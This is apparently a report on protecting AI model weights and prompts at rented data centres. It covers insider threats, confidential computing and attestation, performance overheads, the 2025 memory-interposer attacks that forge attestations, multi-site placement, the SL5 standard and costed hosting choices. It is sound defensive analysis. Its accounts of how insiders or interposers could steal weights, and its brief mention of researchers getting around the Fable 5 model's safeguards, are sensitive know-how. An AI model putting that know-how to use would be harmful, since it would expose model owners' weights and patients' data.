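Developers that rely on cloud companies have little direct control over any of this. Anthropic added goals for data-centre physical security to its roadmap in October 2026, as it expanded its own building programme. It acknowledged that its isolated prototypes had not focused on physical controls.

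### Measures against roles

The table assumes that the host applies each measure properly. In the first three role columns, one person acts alone.

| Measure | Hardware technician | System administrator | Firmware or support engineer | Executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies and authorised people | Fewer drives worth stealing | Little effect | Little effect | Can restore permissions |
| Approval by two people | No effect on a stolen drive | Stops use of the approved route | Stops unreviewed changes if the rule covers code | Weak if both approvers report to the executive |
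| Customer approval of support access | No effect | Stops access through the support system | Stops routine access, but not in emergencies | No effect on legal demands |
| Logs the customer can read | No effect on a stolen drive | Deters, and helps to identify a thief | Same | May show who acted, but not who gave the order |
| Customer-held key | Makes a stolen drive useless | Protects stored files, but not loaded weights | Same | Same |
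| No operator login | Outside NCC Group's review | Stops access, by design | Stops unapproved software, by design | Could order a new design |
| Outbound cap | No effect on a stolen drive | Slows copying, unless the administrator controls the cap | Slows copying, unless the management network is open | Could order a higher cap |
| Cages, escorts and cameras | Make tampering harder and easier to trace | No effect on remote access | No effect on remote access | Could authorise entry |
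| Destruction of drives | Stops theft of discarded drives | No effect | No effect | Could order an exception |

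## Confidential computing: keeping the machine's operator out

A customer-held key stops protecting a model once a server loads it. Confidential computing aims to protect the loaded model by running it in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that never leave the chip. The host's operating system and hypervisor can start and stop the software in a TEE but can't read its memory. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would reveal what the software is doing. It signs an attestation that identifies the software, so a remote customer can check the machine before sending anything.

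AI services mostly protect a whole virtual machine in this way. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program, which leaves less software to trust. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use for complex workloads.

### One session from start to finish

Suppose the X-ray company runs its finished image-reading model on a rented machine, and a hospital sends it scans. The session below follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and the details of the accelerator's part come from *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026).

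1. **The weights arrive encrypted.** The company encrypts the file, leaves the key with a key service and uploads the file to the host's storage. The host can copy the file but can't read it.
2. **The protected virtual machine starts.** As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes its hash and adds it to a running total called the measurement.
3. **The processor signs an attestation.** It contains the measurement and a public key that the virtual machine has just generated. The matching private key stays inside the TEE.
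4. **The accelerator signs its own attestation.** A program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a random number, and the GPU includes it in a signed report on its firmware and settings. An old report would contain the wrong number. The program also asks Nvidia whether the GPU's certificates are still valid and compares the report with Nvidia's reference values.
5. **The key service decides.** It checks the signatures and looks for the measurement on the company's list of approved software. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. Nothing outside the TEE can open it.
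6. **The virtual machine decrypts the weights** and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link.
7. **The hospital checks the service.** Its software fetches the service's public key and attestation, and refuses to connect if the hardware isn't genuine or the measurement is wrong.
8. **The hospital encrypts a scan with that public key.** The host's network carries only the encrypted form. The TEE decrypts the scan, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

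The measurement in step 2 is a chain of hashes. If H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings, each new component updates the total as follows:

new total = H(old total ‖ H(component)).

Changing any component or the loading order changes every later total. The attestation therefore shows exactly which software started, but not whether that software is any good.

Schambach and colleagues found that attesting an Intel processor and an Nvidia H200 GPU took about 1.2 seconds, with the checking service on the same machine. Attestation happens at the start of a session, not for every token, so the delay hardly matters for a service that runs all day.

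### Separate designs for prompts and weights

Steps 1 to 6 protect the company's weights, and steps 7 and 8 protect the hospital's scans. A service can implement either set of steps without the other. In one common arrangement, the provider's receiving server decrypts each prompt before passing it to the TEE, so the provider can't read the weights but can read every prompt. A buyer told that a model "runs in a TEE" should ask where prompts are decrypted.

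The X-ray company's hospital summariser uses an open model, so only the prompts need protection. The company's report-drafting model contains traces of patient records, so its weights need protection as well as its prompts. The image-reading model also needs both kinds of protection.

The program inside the TEE can read both the weights and the prompts. The model owner therefore also needs to be sure that the program never sends out the weights, and the data owner that it never stores the prompts. A model owner that builds the program alone could add a line that logs prompts, and a provider that builds it could add one that leaks weights.

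Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that all parties can read the source code and that the build process is reproducible, so that each party can compile the source and check that the result is identical to the file the provider runs. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties agree on signed files, allowed network connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing keys, and review source code only for the most sensitive deployments. This is easier to negotiate when the code is proprietary, but the data owner then has to trust someone else's account of what the approved program does.

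### Where to put the key service

The key service can undo all of this if the wrong party controls it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own cloud | Ready-made support for checking attestations | The host, or a thief with the owner's administrator account, can change the rules and decrypt the weights |
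| A machine the model owner controls elsewhere | The host can't change the rules | The owner has to write the attestation checks and secure the connection, and mistakes are easy |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because many TEEs have no permanent storage for keys |

The host's own key service is the most convenient choice, but it makes little sense for an owner whose main worry is the host. RAND's SL4 effectively requires the key to stay inside the TEE.

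The owner also has to remove a software version's measurement from the approved list as soon as it retires that version. Otherwise, if engineers find a flaw in version 3 and move to version 4, an attacker can start version 3 again, pass the attestation and exploit the flaw. For very sensitive models, the owner can keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

Encrypted copies still need some care, because a thief can store one for years in the hope that the key leaks or better computers break the encryption.

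### Accelerators with built-in protection and bridged ones

A TEE on the processor doesn't automatically cover the accelerator, which is a separate device. Some accelerators have their own protection. Engineers can attach others to a protected virtual machine that has sole control of the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach bridging and describe it as "not airtight".

| | Built-in protection | Bridged accelerator |
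|---|---|---|
| Data on the link from the processor | Encrypted | Readable |
| Evidence about the chip | The chip signs its own attestation | The attestation covers only the machine that controls the chip |
| Debugging tools | The chip switches them off | Software has to switch them off, if the chip allows it |
| Example | Nvidia H100 and later | Anthropic's research design of 2025 |

Anthropic chose bridging because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Its design puts a small program, the loader, on a separate virtual machine. The loader decrypts weights and prompts, sends them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. It accepts only signed programs that several engineers have reviewed. Most of the inference software stays outside that virtual machine, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights and prompts at risk.

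This design limits what an intruder can do after breaking into the inference software. It doesn't keep the host out. Anthropic said it would rely on its providers to secure the hypervisor and the building until the hardware improved. Anthropic also called the work early research and didn't promise to deploy it. It has suggested having the loader cap outbound data, or run a request only after a safety classifier has signed it.

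Nvidia's support for confidential computing begins with the H100 and H200 and continues in the Blackwell generation, including the B200. The older A100 lacks it, and Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that Nvidia's support also excluded GPUs divided among several users. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, so several protected H100s have to exchange data through the host's processors. Blackwell chips encrypt both.

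Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's GPUs may not offer the same protection, because support differs between chip generations and between rental services. A buyer can ask the host whether the specific chip, in the type of machine being rented, signs its own attestation. Even a supported chip may come with limits. For example, Google Cloud's confidential H100 machines have a single GPU, so a model has to fit in 80 gigabytes of memory.

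### What protection costs in speed

Published estimates of the slowdown from confidential computing range from almost zero to more than 50%, mainly because the tests used different software and workloads. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200s, changing only the confidential settings. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, rented H100 machines from Azure. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested one H100 on Google Cloud for Mozilla. Schambach and colleagues tested an H200 with short requests of 128 input tokens and 128 output tokens.

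| Test | Hardware and model size | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, tuned software | Four or eight B200s, 229 billion weights | 1.5% on four GPUs, about 3% on eight |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200, 8 billion weights | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training | Eight B200s, 41 and 43 billion weights | 10% to 13%, or 24% with an 8-bit number format |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, 7 billion weights | 4% to 8% |
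| Wang and colleagues | One H100, 7 and 30 billion weights | 15% and 17.5% fewer tokens per second; 22% and 28% longer wait for the first token |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, 8 billion weights | 35% to 63%, falling as more requests run together |

Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as percentages of the lower, protected speed. The table uses the unprotected speed as the baseline.

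In the B200 tests, encryption added about 12 microseconds to each command the processor sent to the GPU, and producing each token takes many small commands. A 9-billion-weight model in one popular serving program needed roughly 185 commands per step, so encryption added about 2.2 milliseconds. That made the step about 50% longer than the 4.5 milliseconds it took without protection. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by bundling the commands into one package, called a CUDA graph.

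A second delay arises when the GPU returns each finished token. Standard software does this while the GPU works on the next token, but under protection the GPU has to wait. Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a separate worker and cut the performance loss on a single GPU to below 1%. They tested this on a 72-billion-weight model, where fixed delays matter less than on the 8-billion-weight model that had lost 34% to 39%. But the time per token also fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, close to the unprotected speed, so the improvement looks real. The fix wasn't yet standard in the main serving programs in June 2026.

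With several GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between them, especially while they process the prompt. When the 229-billion-weight model generated 2,048 tokens from a 1,024-token prompt, the overhead was a low single-digit percentage. With only 256 tokens of output, it rose to about 14%. The X-ray company's summariser takes in long reports and produces short summaries, so if it needs several GPUs, the headline figure of 1% to 3% would be too low.

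Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they measured neither security nor the time needed for attestation and start-up. Their method is careful and they publish unflattering results, but nobody independent seems to have repeated the B200 tests. The Mozilla team ran its tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts a machine, switched off, so its figures don't describe a fully secured system. The team also found that the larger model reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests with confidential computing on and 40 with it off, a difference that buyers would miss if they tested only a lightly loaded server.

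A service that needs 20 ordinary servers would need 21 at a 3% performance loss, 24 at 15% and 31 at 35%. The best and worst cases differ by ten servers, so it is worth paying an engineer to tune the software before ordering them. The slower link to the GPU matters mainly at start-up. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second with protection and 51.6 without, so loading 156 gigabytes of weights would take about 45 seconds instead of 3.

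A training run that takes 30 days on an ordinary eight-GPU server would take 33 or 34 days on a protected one. Runs across many servers will probably slow down more, because protection blocks direct network transfers into GPU memory. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between protected H100 machines, compared with 40 between ordinary ones.

A small model may not need a GPU. In the ETH Zurich tests, protection reduced the throughput of Intel CPUs by less than 10% on a single chip. With few requests at a time, protected GPUs cost up to twice as much per token as protected CPUs. The CPUs lost this price advantage as prompts grew longer or more requests arrived together.

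### The physical attacks of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published attacks that defeat these protections by watching or altering the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. Each attack uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. The attacks exploit the processors' deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them.

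| Attack | Equipment | Type of memory | Protections broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, used in current servers | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, attestation of Nvidia GPUs |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4, the older type | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | A similar interposer | DDR4 | Intel SGX |

All of these attacks need physical access to the server. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says limited access to the motherboard is enough. TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel, according to Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. That requirement stops a casual visitor but not a host, which already controls the kernel on its own machines. WireTap is passive, and the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel and AMD Trusted Enclaves,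 a Foundation For Network Security* (2025) describes it as invisible throughout.

TEE.fail did the most damage because it broke attestation as well as secrecy. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extracted keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can run a customer's workload on an unprotected machine and still produce a valid attestation (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker could then read the data or return false answers. Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the protected virtual machine, so it failed too. In the X-ray company's session, the key service would release the weights' key to an unprotected machine in step 5, and the hospital would see nothing wrong in step 7.

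Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. They knew of no real-world attack that used the technique.

The manufacturers' position is consistent, but it conflicts with how companies market confidential computing, as protection even from whoever runs the machine. Cohere lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as invasive chip probing, as a remaining risk. Using an interposer made from parts costing less than $1,000 is much easier than probing a chip.

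### When the feared party owns the building

Confidential computing still makes theft much harder for most provider insiders. At the X-ray company's GPU host, any of three administrators could have copied a checkpoint without help and deleted the evidence. With a working TEE, an administrator can't do this over the network. A technician who can open the server usually has no login, so the TEE.fail attack would require an administrator and a technician working together, or one person with both kinds of access. The company can therefore ask the host to keep administrators out of the data hall and not to give technicians server logins.

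The host's management can order an administrator and a technician to work together, schedule the job as a repair and edit the records afterwards. In the dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, Habryka described a similar attack, in which a cloud company sends its own team to steal the weights. Confidential computing would force such a team to tamper with hardware, which leaves more witnesses than copying the weights remotely, but it would not reliably stop them.

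A stolen signing key also creates a risk beyond the machine it came from. If the company's key service accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor, it may accept one that an attacker signed with a key extracted in a different building. The company can reduce this risk by approving only machines whose location it knows, but that doesn't prevent a host from tampering with an approved machine.

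RAND requires trusted execution environments (TEEs) to be protected against physical attacks at Security Level 4 (SL4). Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from their threat models, so their chips can't meet the requirement without locked cages, tamper detection and supervised repairs. Someone other than the party the model owner fears must control those measures. An owner that seriously fears its host's management should put the machines in a building the owner controls, or choose a host that wouldn't profit from the weights.

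### What the customer still has to trust

The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. Every attestation depends on keys that the manufacturer put into the chip and on firmware that outsiders often can't inspect. Cohere acknowledges that some low-level components of its service are closed source. Attestation can confirm that these components are genuine and identify which version is running, but it wouldn't detect a flaw or deliberate weakness in that version.

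The software inside the TEE needs as much attention as the hardware. A programming error can let an attacker read protected memory through a malicious input, however good the encryption is. The software may also give administrators access. Many services manage their programs with Kubernetes, and Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its contents. Their system releases keys only to an approved program and blocks attempts to save that program's memory to a file. Cohere uses a policy, covered by the attestation, to restrict what can run inside the virtual machine. A buyer should ask every provider who can open a command line inside the TEE, because "no access from the host" doesn't rule out this kind of access.

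Someone also has to check the attestation. NEAR AI, which sells confidential inference, describes the weakness of services whose operator both produces and verifies the evidence. The company now uses Intel's independent attestation service. This is better than self-certification, though Intel is vouching for its own chips.

The host of a TEE can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they use, and it can switch the machine off. But if a court demands the prompts, a host that has only encrypted copies can't simply hand over readable ones. To get them, it would have to either change the software, which would change the measurement, or tamper with the hardware.

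### Apple, Cohere and NEAR AI

Several companies already offer confidential inference. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers, and runs it on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple publishes the server software in a public log, and a user's device sends a request only to servers it can verify are running a listed version. Cohere offers businesses Model Vault Encrypted, which runs on dedicated machines, and NEAR AI Cloud runs models in Intel TDX virtual machines.

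| | Apple Private Cloud Compute | Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | NEAR AI Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | People with Apple devices | Businesses | Businesses and developers |
| Protected hardware | Apple's server chips | Intel or AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs | Intel processors with TDX |
| Who checks the servers | The user's device | Software on the customer's side, with help from Intel or Nvidia | NEAR AI and Intel |
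| Who makes the chips and who runs the service | Apple does both | Separate companies | Separate companies |

Apple controls the whole system, so the user's device can check everything automatically, which makes the service easy to use. Outside researchers can inspect the published software. But the user has to trust Apple alone for the chips, the software and the security of the buildings, so the design offers little protection against Apple's own management. Cohere splits these jobs among companies, so a dishonest operator would have to exploit a flaw in another company's hardware or gain physical access to it.

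Cohere's customers should also find out which processor they will get. On Intel machines, Intel signs a record of each check that an auditor can verify later. On AMD machines, the customer's own software does the check and signs the record with a temporary key, so Cohere says a third party can't verify it afterwards. A hospital that has to prove to a regulator how it handled patient data should prefer the Intel version. A European hospital also needs written confirmation of its vault's region, because Cohere's *Supported Models* lists the United States as the main location for encrypted vaults.

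These services are mainly for people who want to protect their prompts. The X-ray company also wants to protect its weights, so it would have to rent confidential machines and run its own key service. Its engineers would be responsible for the approved list, the attestation checks and the software inside the TEE. For a small company, that work could easily cost more than the extra servers.

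## Placing training runs and weights across several sites

A model owner that uses a single host has to trust only one set of administrators. The largest developers rent from many hosts at once, and every site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights. How freely a developer can choose those sites depends first on whether it is using them for training or inference.

### Why training is harder to place than inference

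Training puts more data at risk at once than inference does. When the X-ray company runs its finished model on rented machines, those machines hold only the scans hospitals are sending at that moment. To train the model there, the company has to hand over its whole 200-terabyte archive, so a single breach could expose every patient in it. The model's checkpoints also accumulate at the same site.

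A large training run also needs a site with an unusually large number of connected accelerators. Each accelerator works on a share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The accelerators have to combine these changes, known as gradients, before the next step can begin, so one slow connection can hold up all of them. Guo and Tomlinson describe networks that connect tens of thousands of accelerators, with one kind of link within a rack and another between racks. Few sites have that many free at once, so an owner may have to accept a host it would otherwise have rejected. Inference is easier to spread across sites because each group of accelerators can answer its own requests, so twenty small sites can do the work of one large one.

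Moving a training run after it has started is slow. A petabyte of training data (1,000 terabytes) takes more than nine days to copy at 10 gigabits per second. Engineers also tune their software to one type of chip, so a run that began on Amazon's Trainium chips can't simply continue on Nvidia GPUs. An inference service is easier to move, because the owner can start the model at a new site and redirect a few requests at a time.

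The drawback of inference is that it puts finished weights in more places, because customers want capacity near them or in a region their contracts require. Anthropic's 2026 agreement with Amazon, for example, adds inference capacity in Asia and Europe, according to AI Bloom Daily, a news site. A sensible default is to train at the best-protected site that is large enough, keep the checkpoints there, and send out only the final weights.

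### Links between training sites

If no single site is large enough, a developer can split a training run across several. The sites then have to exchange gradients, which take up about as much space as the model. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Speed of the link | Time to send one full update |
|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds |
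| 100 gigabits per second | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days |

A run may need many thousands of updates, so the developer either pays for very fast links or has each site train separately for a while before combining the results. Combining them less often saves bandwidth but can make the training less effective.

When a training run is split across sites, encryption protects the gradients sent between them, but a cap on outbound data no longer protects the weights. The legitimate traffic is as large as the weights, so a thief could send a copy over the same connection. The gradients are also sensitive, because someone with an early checkpoint, every later update and the training settings could probably reconstruct the finished model.

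### How Anthropic and OpenAI spread their work

Anthropic trains Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. It made many deals in 2026, mainly because it was short of computing capacity. Anthropic said its growth had put an "inevitable strain" on its infrastructure and made Claude less reliable at peak hours. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) links the same shortage to strict limits on how much developers could use.

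Anthropic probably turned to a rival because it needed capacity quickly. In May, it agreed to take all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic expected access within a month and raised its usage limits immediately. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Elon Musk said he was willing to lease the site because his company had already moved its own training to Colossus 2.

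Price, chips and investment mattered more in the deal with Amazon. Anthropic promised in April to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Amazon emphasises the price performance of its own chips, and Anthropic was already using more than a million of them. Amazon also agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic, with an option for up to $20 billion more, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). In the November 2025 deal with Microsoft, Anthropic likewise agreed to buy a large amount of Azure capacity and Microsoft agreed to invest in Anthropic. The agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom covers several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027, and Anthropic again gave rising demand as the reason.

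Anthropic later signed with several newer hosts. International Business Times' *Anthropic Strikes $45 Billion Deal With Nscale for AI Computing Power* describes six-year contracts with Nscale, a British company founded in 2024, for a site in West Virginia, and with Volta, founded in January 2026, for one in Norway. It also lists a $50 billion deal with the cloud company Fluidstack. The news outlet The Information counted about $517 billion of Anthropic agreements for 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). Some of this capacity won't exist until late 2027, so the contracts don't show where Claude's weights are today.

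OpenAI has also moved beyond a single supplier. Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. The policy blogger elsiejang1 notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that OpenAI has since made large deals with Oracle and AWS, and that in October 2025 it announced agreements with the chip companies Broadcom and AMD to reduce its reliance on Nvidia. OpenAI's proprietary models are available through both Azure and Amazon Bedrock, so copies of the finished models are probably on both Microsoft's and Amazon's machines.

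Anthropic explains these deals mostly by citing demand, price and reliability. It doesn't seem to have said publicly how each host will protect the weights, beyond its general promise to apply its ASL-3 standard wherever it deploys models. Outsiders also can't tell which models run at which site. A two-year-old host may have excellent security, but it has had little time to prove it, and a developer short of capacity has little leverage to demand costly improvements.

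### Whether weights are only as safe as the weakest site

elsiejang1 argues that a model's weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. RAND's list of attacks, which Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, reproduces, supports the concern. It includes finding extra copies with weaker protection and getting physical access to devices in other locations.

Differences between chips make the problem worse. elsiejang1 concluded from public documents that Nvidia's GPUs were the only accelerators at leading US developers with confidential computing built into the chip. A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support it. Unless that has changed, a developer that uses all three chip families can't give its weights the same protection everywhere.

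Suppose each site has a 1% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the risks are independent. By the earlier formula for repeated attacks, the chance of at least one theft across five sites is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^5 ≈ 4.9%.

If five sites each have an independent 1% risk, the overall risk is about 4.9%, almost five times that of any one site, so the slogan that a system is only as secure as its weakest site is too optimistic. If one site has a 5% risk and the other four 1%, the total is about 8.7%. Bringing the worst site's risk down to 1% reduces the total to 4.9%, whereas closing one of the good sites reduces it only to 7.8%. An owner with money for one improvement should usually spend it on the worst site.

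The risks at different sites aren't independent. If all five sites run the same flawed software, an attacker who can break into one can break into the rest, so the extra sites add little risk. An attacker with time for only one attempt will choose the easiest site, and the slogan fits this case best. However the risks are related, if each of five sites has a 1% chance of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one is between 1% and 5%. Having separate staff at each site pushes that chance towards 5%, because each site has its own people to bribe.

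Spreading the work also has benefits. Suppose each site is out of service 1% of the time, again independently, and that any one of them could carry the whole load:

| Sites | Chance of a theft in a year | Time with no service in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 88 hours |
| 2 | 2% | 53 minutes |
| 5 | 4.9% | Far less than a second |

The second site brings nearly all the benefit, and the next three mostly add risk. But this depends on the remaining sites having enough spare capacity to take over a lost site's customers, which is rarely true for a developer that signed its contracts because it was short of computers. If all five sites are full, losing one removes a fifth of the service.

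A second provider also helps if the first one ends the contract or raises its prices, but not if a government acts against the model itself. For example, the US order of June 2026 made Fable 5 unavailable on Anthropic's own services as well as on Bedrock.

The owner can keep much of the protection without storing every model at every site. An encrypted backup at a second site, with the key kept elsewhere, guards against loss. The newest models can stay at the best-protected sites while older ones run more widely. elsiejang1 warns that such rules become harder to keep as the mix of hosts and chips grows. A written list of the models allowed at each site, enforced by the service that releases the keys, is more reliable than letting whichever team needs capacity decide.

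### The SL5 Standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is much stricter about placement. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it mainly for companies whose models are close to automating AI research. Version 0.1 is a preliminary draft that focuses on measures with long lead times.

The developer builds a network that has no outside connections but can span several buildings through encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Every machine that reads the weights directly sits in an isolated area of this network called a Weight Enclave. Training, inference and fine-tuning happen there. Only tested and signed software may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

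An enclave must fit within one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so anything too large to send under that limit has to travel on encrypted drives. A model can stay under the limit by doing its lengthy reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer.

This rule severely restricts split training runs. At 1 megabit per second, the two-terabyte update in the earlier example would take 185 days to send. A courier could deliver it on a drive within a day, and the standard describes daily exchanges by drive as a speculative option for one kind of training. A run that needs an exchange every few seconds would have to stay in one building.

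The building requirements come from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets:

- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, without windows unless safety law requires them.
- Radio shielding and filtered power stop signals from leaking out, and no wireless devices are allowed.
- Racks in the enclaves have their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.
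- Every entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorised person.

Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. They sit for interviews, disclose their background in detail, undergo a new check every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the job. At a rented site, these rules would also apply to the host's technicians.

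A developer can't add all this quickly. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, but the standard requires the accelerator to enforce it independently. Shielded buildings also take years to plan and construct. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants the slow work finished by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could switch on full protection within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

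Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, writes that no existing site or plan could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. He expects full-scale sites to cost tens of billions of dollars and recommends starting with small government pilots that run only inference.

Thiergart and colleagues list three main questions that they can't yet answer:

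1. **Can private companies vet their staff well enough?** They lack the powers of a government clearance system, and may need the state's help.
2. **Can anyone reliably detect data designed to sabotage a model?** Current methods don't stop sophisticated attackers, although the standard requires companies to screen all incoming data.
3. **Can encryption make long-distance links safe enough from the strongest states?** If not, training across several sites may be impossible at this level.

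The third question matters most for placement, because if the answer is no, a developer needs one protected site large enough for its biggest run. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead been renting capacity wherever they can find it. The draft also sets no figure for the outbound limit. It lets a company certify its own buildings, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge may give less assurance than government approval.

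### Sites in other countries

A site abroad is exposed to the local government, which no contract can bind. Police can seize machines, and officials can cut the power or stop equipment from leaving the country. In some countries, the intelligence services can order local staff to cooperate and say nothing about it, and even staff who are loyal to their employer may have no lawful way to refuse.

elsiejang1 points out that the confidential inference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic suits such places, because it assumes that the attacker controls every machine around the protected area. But a state that holds the building can also attack the hardware physically, so the protection is weakest when the local government is itself the threat.

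The owner can limit what could be seized by keeping training data, checkpoints and its newest models at home, and sending abroad only models whose loss it could tolerate. If the key service is in another country, the owner can refuse to restart the model after a seizure. It also needs a way to clear the weights already in memory by shutting down the servers remotely. A site in Norway, a US ally with European privacy law, carries less risk than one where the state routinely directs private companies. Staff checks are harder to compare across borders, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open which checks on foreign staff would count as equivalent to American ones.

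US law requires American companies to get a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to many countries, and the licence may include conditions on how the buyer protects the chips. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department allowed a company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 leading Nvidia chips each, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements.

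The rules for weights are less settled. A January 2025 regulation would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the regulation. A year later, the government used export controls against Fable 5. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, Amazon's researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic then got the same results from every other leading model it tested. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter.

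The US government also wants American AI to spread abroad. Under an executive order of July 2025, companies can propose export packages that combine chips, data centres, models and security measures. elsiejang1 found that the programme called for security measures without specifying what the hardware should provide, so a package could qualify with weak protection for the weights.

A developer planning a foreign site therefore needs to settle the legal questions about the chips and the model separately before it signs a long lease. The Fable controls lasted less than three weeks, but a six-year lease would stay in force through a much longer ban. The lease should let the developer leave, or at least stop paying, if the US government refuses or withdraws a licence.

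## Three hosting decisions worked through with costs

The three organisations in these examples are fictional, as are their workloads, wages, contracts and risk estimates. The prices of models and machines are real and date from autumn 2026.

### A US health insurer that summarises records

The insurer has 200,000 records to summarise each month. An average record takes 5,000 input tokens and its summary takes 1,000 output tokens, so the monthly total is 1 billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens. The insurer has promised the employers that buy its policies that it will process the records in the United States, although HIPAA doesn't require this.

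The insurer starts with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Pricing* lists at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens:

1,000 × $4 + 200 × $20 = $8,000 a month.

US-only inference multiplies every token price by 1.1, which makes the bill $8,800, or 4.4 cents per record.

| Option | Monthly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, worldwide inference | $8,000 | Rejected: breaks the promise to employers |
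| Opus 5.5, US-only | $8,800 | Chosen, with zero retention and a signed health-data agreement |
| Opus 5.5, US-only, in batches | $4,400 | Rejected: Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days |
| Sonnet 5.5, US-only | $4,400 | Rejected after a test |
| Haiku 5.5, US-only | $220 | Rejected after a test |
| Fable 5.2, US-only | $17,600 | Rejected: twice the price, and normally 30 days of storage |
| An open model on four rented GPUs | About $25,000 before staff | Rejected: nearly three times the price |

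The cheaper models are worth testing because location adds only $800, while the choice of model can change the bill by a factor of 40. If a clerk who earns $40 an hour needs five minutes to correct a bad summary, each correction costs $3.33. Sonnet saves $4,400 compared with Opus, which pays for 1,320 corrections, so the saving disappears if Sonnet's summaries need correcting in an additional 0.66% of records. For Haiku, the saving disappears at about 1.3%. In the insurer's invented test, both models exceeded these limits. An insurer with simpler records could easily get the opposite result and cut its bill to a few hundred dollars.

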